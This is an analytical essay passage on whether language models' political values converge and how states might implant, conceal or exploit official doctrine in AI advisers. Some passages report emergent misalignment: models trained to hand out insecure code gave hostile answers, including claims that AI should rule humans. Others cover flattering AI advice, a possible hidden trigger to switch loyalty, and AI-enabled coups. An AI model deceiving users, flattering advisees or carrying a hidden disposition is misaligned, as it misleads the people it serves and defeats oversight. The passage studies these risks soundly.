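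Models from different countries already differ in their evaluations. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without mentioning an interest in opinions. In a new conversation, each model then judged how favourably its own description portrayed the person. When the researchers grouped the models by region, those from Arabic countries differed most clearly from the rest. To show the combined effect of language and region, they also compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were, with a few exceptions, more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The journal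 *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the study (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

Models from the same country also disagreed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with equality and environmental protection, and Alibaba's Qwen rated supporters of Europe and the United States more favourably than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan did. The models compared within each country answered in the same language, so language alone cannot explain these differences. Buyl and colleagues think that developers' choices of data and post-training contribute, but they did not try to identify the causes or measure the creators' own views. A favourable description may reflect missing facts as much as different values. For example, a description of a general that omits a massacre will seem kinder than one that includes it,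 even if both models condemn massacres.

Bladon and Bent provide more direct evidence about post-training. In six of their seven pairs of models, the standard deviation of preferences across countries was between 2.4 and 8.9 percentage points before post-training and between 7.7 and 33.6 afterwards. In six of seven cases, post-training moved the model's view of China in the direction its maker's nationality would suggest, although chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight. The post-trained Qwen model favoured China much more strongly against Japan or the United States than against Indonesia or Venezuela.

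These results suggest that shared text gives models similar starting points, and that post-training then makes them more or less alike depending on what developers want. Developers everywhere want a polite assistant that disapproves of murder, which would produce agreement on most of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, but they want different things where national politics are involved. Capability may matter less than shared text or post-training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites a comparison of 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, in which most leaned to the left or centre-left and size was not a strong predictor of political behaviour.

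A direct test would compare how similar models' preferences are before and after post-training, and would include models such as Talkie that learned from very different text. If preferences converged as models became more capable, but only after post-training, developers would be the likely cause. If they converged before post-training, but only among models trained on the modern web, the cause would be shared text. Convergence between capable models trained on the moral opinions of different centuries would be much harder to attribute to either cause.

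### Would better reasoners agree about right and wrong?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and many believe that careful reasoning can discover these truths, as it does in mathematics. For example, a good reasoner notices when a principle protects one's own citizens but not foreigners, and asks what justifies the difference. Societies with very different traditions came to condemn slavery, and realists often cite this as moral progress of this kind. If both views are right, capable models might reject a state's false moral claims for the same reason they reject false arithmetic.

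Ajayi and colleagues found that models were more coherent when they had time to reason, which supports one small part of this case. But coherence is compatible with many different values. A model would be coherent if it always ranked order above liberty, at home and abroad, for friendly and hostile governments. Moral realism doesn't imply that the official values are mistaken either, since the moral truth may give order more weight than liberal democrats do.

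The main objection is that a model can predict moral talk without endorsing it. To continue a sermon, a party editorial and a dissident's letter, a model must represent what each author values, but it doesn't need its own view about which of them is right. Suppose two models agree on every fact about the world and about every author, but differ on whether order matters more than liberty. They would assign the same probability to every next word, so pretraining could not select one over the other. Pretraining can, however, correct factual errors, because a model that is wrong about the distance from Beijing to Shanghai will eventually mispredict text that depends on it, such as a railway timetable.

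Moral realists can reply that moral facts help explain what people do. On this view, the injustice of slavery helped cause slaves to rebel and others to oppose it, so a model that represented injustice would predict history better. A sceptic will answer that the suffering of the slaves and the beliefs of the abolitionists already explain these events, so representing injustice as well would not improve the model's predictions. Even if the realist is right, the model would only have learned which acts are unjust. It could use that knowledge to predict rebellions without preferring justice, just as a general who wanted to suppress them might.

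The truth probes described earlier don't settle whether models represent moral truths as a kind of fact. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on empirical facts also worked on ethical judgements, but the probe may have responded to what most people accept, and nearly everyone accepts the ethical judgements that are easiest to label.

Huh and colleagues' counterexample shows why their argument offers realists little help. They ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". A photograph can show a woman addressing a crowd, or the police taking her away, but not that she ought to have been free to speak. Someone who thought the police were right could accept everything in it. The similarity between vision and language models is some of the best evidence that models converge on something outside their text, but it is therefore no evidence that they converge on values.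 Language models can represent the sentence, but in the terms of Huh and colleagues' derivation, the event behind it is a person stating a belief. Models that converge on such events will agree about who defends free speech and in what words, but they need not agree that it is worth defending. Huh and colleagues say that abstract concepts will require a more nuanced version of their hypothesis.

### How far a doctrine can retreat

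A model could therefore accept every checkable fact about June 1989 and still share the Chinese government's priorities. Its account would include soldiers shooting civilians in the streets and a realistic estimate of hospital admissions, but it would conclude that the leaders were right because stability came first. Chinese officials have sometimes argued in much this way. In 2019 the defence minister, Wei Fenghe, called the government's response the correct policy and pointed to the country's stability since then, an argument that does not depend on denying any of the deaths.

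A doctrine under pressure from evidence can retreat in stages:

1. The army killed no peaceful demonstrators.
2. The army killed some, but only because rioters attacked it first.
3. Without the use of force, China would have collapsed as the Soviet Union did.
4. Order matters more than the right to protest.

Hospital records and witnesses can refute the first claim, and the timing of the shooting bears on the second. Evidence is weak on the third and can hardly contradict the fourth, which is a value judgement. But the fourth claim doesn't justify what the army did by itself. Someone who believes that order matters more than protest could still condemn the shooting if they thought the protest threatened nothing serious or the police could have dispersed it without guns. To reach the official conclusion, they would also have to accept two factual claims, that order was in danger and that only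 force could save it.

The same is true of a doctrine as a whole. Evidence cannot refute "Prosperity and harmony are good", but almost every government would agree with it, so it gives nobody a reason to obey one party in particular. A ruling party that wants its doctrine to justify its rule must also claim that its rule produces these goods, or that its absence would destroy them. A famine or a recession can contradict the first claim. The second is the safest claim that still justifies the party's power, because it concerns a history that nobody can observe. A capable model trained on all the available evidence might well doubt it, but would have no decisive evidence that it is false.

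## Would a state want a model that believes its doctrine?

A state that could implant its doctrine in a model might still choose not to. Officials will want to use models to forecast harvests, judge foreign governments and find out what citizens think, and a model that holds false beliefs may do some of this work badly. The state has three main options.

| | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A model that knows the facts and conceals them | Its knowledge remains available for planning | Users may get the facts out of it |
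| A model that holds the doctrine | It gives the official version even in situations nobody foresaw | It gives bad advice wherever a false doctrine affects a decision |
| One model for the public and another for officials | Officials get accurate advice, and the public gets the official version | The officials' model may leak |

Official doctrine also changes. In 1981 the Chinese Communist Party condemned the Cultural Revolution, which it had celebrated ten years earlier. A developer could probably update a concealing model with new instructions or a little more post-training. To update a believing model, the developer would have to replace the old doctrine and all the beliefs connected to it.

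### Why rulers find it hard to learn the truth

In the 1990s the economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to tell him what they think, so he can't tell how much of his support is genuine.

Another economist, Timur Kuran, uses the term preference falsification for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. Suppose 8 per cent of a province's residents tell an official survey that they are unhappy with the government. If s is the share who really are unhappy and h is the share of those people who will admit it, the survey measures only the product:

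s × h = 0.08

If 8 per cent of people surveyed say they are unhappy, perhaps 10 per cent are unhappy and most of them say so (0.10 × 0.80), or perhaps 80 per cent are unhappy and few dare to say so (0.80 × 0.10). Surveying more people wouldn't show which is true.

Kuran used preference falsification to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. If ten people will each join a protest once a certain number of others have joined, and those numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, one person protests and nobody follows. But if one of the two people waiting for two protesters needs only one, that person joins, which brings in the other, then the person waiting for three, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Before the second person joined, a ruler watching the street would have seen one protester in either case.

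A language model trained on what citizens write would have the same problem, because it would learn to predict what frightened people say in public. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes a similar point about surveillance systems, which learn from evasive and censored signals when the population is afraid. The paper adds that officials also distort the data, because their careers depend on the numbers they report.

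Their argument about rare events is less relevant here. If one person in 10,000 is a dissident and a system is 99 per cent accurate, scanning a million people will catch 99 of the 100 dissidents and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. But a ruler who only wants to know how many people are unhappy doesn't need to identify them. He needs to know h, which better software does not provide.

Authoritarian governments therefore have a reason to tolerate some criticism. Liu and colleagues review research suggesting that complaints help rulers discover corrupt officials and failed policies before anger spreads, so rulers gain from permitting complaints while suppressing messages that could organise people. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) mentions speculation in a 2013 study that China removed online complaints more slowly than one might expect because the complaints informed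 the leadership.

Unlike the state, a company that runs a chatbot gains little from tolerating criticism, and a regulator is more likely to punish it for a forbidden answer than for a needless refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore expect companies to restrict more than the state's own censors would. They also point out that people can find and count deleted posts, but only the user sees a refusal. The state could still learn something from users' questions if companies passed them on, but users who suspected this would soon stop asking.

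### Restricted news and official biology

China's leaders have long read news that they kept from the public. The state news agency, Xinhua, compiles *Reference News*, a digest of foreign reports that originally went only to a small number of officials. In 1957 Mao Zedong announced that its circulation would rise from 2,000 to 400,000, and compared reading hostile material to being vaccinated. He evidently expected readers to learn what foreigners said without giving up their own beliefs. The public could not buy the digest freely until the 1980s. Xinhua's reporters also write internal reports for senior leaders about matters that the newspapers omit, such as corruption and protests.

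This arrangement resembles having separate models for officials and the public, and has the same weakness, because an internal report can contain only what somebody dared to write down. During the Great Leap Forward in 1958, local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the real figure was about 200 million, and took grain from the countryside based on inflated reports.

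Suppose a province harvests 10 million tonnes and reports 15 million. If the state takes a quarter of the reported harvest, it removes 3.75 million tonnes and leaves 6.25 million. Taking a quarter of the real harvest would have left 7.5 million. An adviser with no doctrine would make the same mistake if it trusted the reports.

In the Soviet Union, the doctrine itself was wrong. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with Stalin's support, rejected genetics and taught that plants could pass on characteristics they had acquired from their surroundings. The Soviet agricultural academy endorsed his views in 1948, and institutes dismissed geneticists. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had already died in prison in 1943. Lysenko also claimed that plants of the same species do not compete, so foresters who followed his advice planted tree seedlings in dense clusters, and many of the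 seedlings died. It is hard to say how much his ideas reduced food production, because collectivisation also damaged farming, but his influence held back Soviet genetics until the mid-1960s.

Soviet physicists fared better. Ideologues also attacked relativity and quantum mechanics, and officials planned a conference for 1949 that might have condemned both theories, but they cancelled it. The usual explanation is that the physicists building the atomic bomb needed both theories. It is obvious when a bomb fails to explode, whereas officials can blame a poor harvest on the weather or sabotage. A false doctrine can therefore last longer in fields where the cause of a failure is unclear, and a state that trained such a doctrine into the AI models its scientists use might take years to notice the harm.

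### Would an AI adviser correct its rulers or mislead them?

Farrell and colleagues argue that machine learning could make the dictator's problem worse. Governments learn from feedback whether their policies work. In a democracy, elections, a free press and an opposition provide that feedback, however imperfectly. Autocrats lack these sources and may see machine learning as a substitute. But the leader's ideology influences what the system measures, what it optimises and how officials interpret the results, so the output tends to confirm what the leader already believed. For example, a system trained on arrest records to identify dissidents will flag the groups the police already suspected. Those groups can protest in a democracy, but in an autocracy the error may go uncorrected.

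Their examples are better evidence that autocrats lack good information than that AI makes this worse. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases. When Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, local officials bypassed it and, until important political meetings had ended, kept repeating that there were no new cases. In Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved people into urban apartments to improve the statistics. In both cases, people corrupted the information before any algorithm could process it.

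Farrell and colleagues were also writing before the public release of ChatGPT, mainly about systems that classify and score. Language models are usually trained on a lot of foreign text, and the experiments on censored Chinese models suggest that these models store facts the Chinese government denies. A leader with access to such a model could learn things about history and foreign affairs that no arrest record contains, but not how many patients a hospital in Wuhan had admitted that morning.

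Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, is more optimistic. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that honest AI advisers could have helped contain Covid-19. Leaders could have trusted a system that their own allies had built or checked, and learned from it early how badly an epidemic would damage the party. Local officials could have cited its advice to protect themselves from blame. Shulman's best guess is that AI will lead people to agree on empirical questions that have an answer. He expects developers in every country to get the same answers if they train models for predictive accuracy and then use tools to read what the models treat as true.

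This is close to the convergence argument and has the same gap. Training a model to predict what people write is different from training it to predict what happens. A ruler who wanted Shulman's adviser would have to test its forecasts against events and let the results override the official reports.

Shulman also thinks a regime could build capable advisers that hold official beliefs. They would reason normally about whether a program will run or whether the taps in a house will work, but differently about sensitive subjects. He says this would require "some amount of doublethink". That seems right for a doctrine with many consequences, but isolated claims may need less of it. Slocum and colleagues' models used a false result of the Kansas vote in their reasoning without a separate set of rules for Kansas.

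Shulman worries more about what these systems would do to the rulers. Suppose a party promotes people according to a loyalty score and uses AI to raise the scores. If sincere believers score higher, the party will gradually fill its leadership with people who can't see where the doctrine is wrong. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system even though he thought it was terrible in many ways, and a good enough loyalty test would presumably have stopped him. Shulman calls this danger leaders getting "high on their own supply". He suggests that publishing research on these dynamics could help some regimes avoid delusions they would not have wanted.

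*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* suggests that a ruler who knows his adviser flatters him can only partly correct for it. Its economic model describes an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the person it advises feels, so it tilts its advice towards what that person would like to believe. Sophisticated users can remove the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less because the advice also responds less to the facts. If an adviser always adds 2 million tonnes to the harvest, the ruler can subtract them, but if it reports "about 10 million" whether the harvest was 7 million or 10 million, he can't tell which it was.

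### When does a false belief cost anything?

A false belief costs nothing until it changes a decision. Suppose a ministry must decide whether to import grain as a precaution. Importing costs c, a shortage without imports would cost L, and p is the probability of a shortage. The ministry should import if

p × L > c

Suppose c is 10 and L is 100, so importing makes sense whenever p is above 0.10. If the true probability is 0.30 but doctrine leads the adviser to estimate 0.05, the ministry will not import. Its expected loss is 30, when it could have paid 10 to import, so the false belief costs it 20. If the true probability is 0.08, the estimate is still wrong, but the error costs nothing because the ministry would not have imported anyway.

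The cost of a doctrine therefore depends on how many decisions its claims affect and how close those decisions are.

| Official claim | A decision it affects | Likely cost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bad weather alone caused the famine | How much grain to take after a poor harvest | Large |
| The neighbouring country's people would welcome our army | Whether to invade | Very large |
| Citizens support the government | When to make concessions | Large |
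| The army killed no peaceful demonstrators in 1989 | Few decisions today | Small |

Farrell and colleagues give a possible example of the second row. They think Vladimir Putin decided to invade Ukraine in 2022 partly because he misjudged Ukrainian morale. He had written the year before that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and advisers may have hesitated to contradict him. It is hard to know whether the doctrine caused the misjudgement or only made it easier to accept.

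A model that believed the official version of June 1989 could still plan railways well. It could even predict how bereaved families and foreign governments would act, since it could represent their beliefs without sharing them. The belief would matter more to a security ministry preparing for future unrest. The commander of one Chinese army refused to lead his troops into Beijing in 1989, and a model that knew only a version that left out such refusals might overestimate how reliably soldiers obey.

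False doctrines about harvests and wars make a model less capable, but a false doctrine about a single past event mostly does not. It may still do some harm, since implanting one falsehood made Sutradhar and Roger's models worse at telling real things from fictional ones.

### What concealment requires

A model that believes the official version can answer every question from one account. A model that conceals the truth must store both what happened and what it may say, and recognise every question that calls for the official version, which it will sometimes fail to do. If users ask it 100,000 sensitive questions a day and it recognises 99.9 per cent of them, it will still miss 100 a day. The developer can make it more cautious, but it will then refuse more harmless requests.

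Unfamiliar tasks are a greater difficulty because the developer can't train for all of them. Suppose someone asks a model to correct errors in the admission records of Beijing's hospitals for June 1989. A concealing model might leave the gunshot wounds in place, since nothing about the task resembles a political question. A model that believed the official version might mark them as typing errors. Its belief would make it conform better but do the task worse. Ozerov found that Chinese models became less favourable to China inside coding software, which suggests that conformity does weaken in unfamiliar settings.

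Training a model to say things it represents as false may also change how it behaves on other subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without mentioning them. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should rule over humans. Researchers at OpenAI later found a similar effect after training models on wrong advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance.

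These results don't show that training a model on any falsehood will affect its behaviour elsewhere. When the users in Betley and colleagues' examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, the effect largely disappeared. The model seems to have generalised more from the assistant's willingness to harm a trusting user than from the bad code itself. A developer may therefore run little risk by training a model to decline political questions openly, and more by training it to deceive people who trust it, though neither experiment used political falsehoods. People use censored Chinese models for a great deal of ordinary work, so any such effect in them can't be overwhelming.

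Synthetic documents might avoid this side effect, because they change what the model believes without showing it a dishonest assistant. Sutradhar and Roger measured a different kind of damage in their models, which became more credulous. No experiment has yet compared the two methods on the same political claim and tested for both dishonesty and credulity on unrelated subjects.

### Separate models for the public and for officials

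Keeping two versions is easiest if the restriction lies outside the model. Liu and colleagues distinguish restrictions in the software that runs a service from those in the model's parameters. A company can switch off a software filter for approved users, so one model can serve the public and the ministries. But the filter doesn't affect anyone who downloads the model and runs it elsewhere. Restrictions in the parameters remain in every copy of the model, including those used by officials who would be better off without them. A state that wants its companies to publish their models abroad and its planners to have accurate advice would probably need two sets of parameters.

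The frank version would then become a secret worth stealing. A leak would reveal more than a leaked issue of an internal bulletin, because anyone with a copy of the model could keep asking it questions. A state could limit the risk by giving fewer people access, but a great many local officials also need accurate advice.

Rulers have usually wanted subordinates to believe the doctrine partly because believers are more likely to obey. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, and argues that advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. If developers can train loyalty directly, a ruler has less need for a model that believes the official history. He could use a loyal model with accurate beliefs about what his army did. But he would have to be sure of its loyalty, and Shulman said in the 80,000 Hours interview that nobody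 could yet rule out a hidden disposition to change sides in response to a secret signal.

A state may find its officials harder to manage than its models. Shulman imagines Iran's ruling clerics noticing that some AI systems weaken their users' faith while others strengthen it. They would choose the second kind for the population, and they might use it themselves as they competed to appear devout. Similarly, an official in a one-party state might avoid the frank model because consulting it looks like doubt. If he suspects that the security service reads his questions, he won't ask whether the leader's campaign has failed, and the leader won't learn of the failure from his reports.
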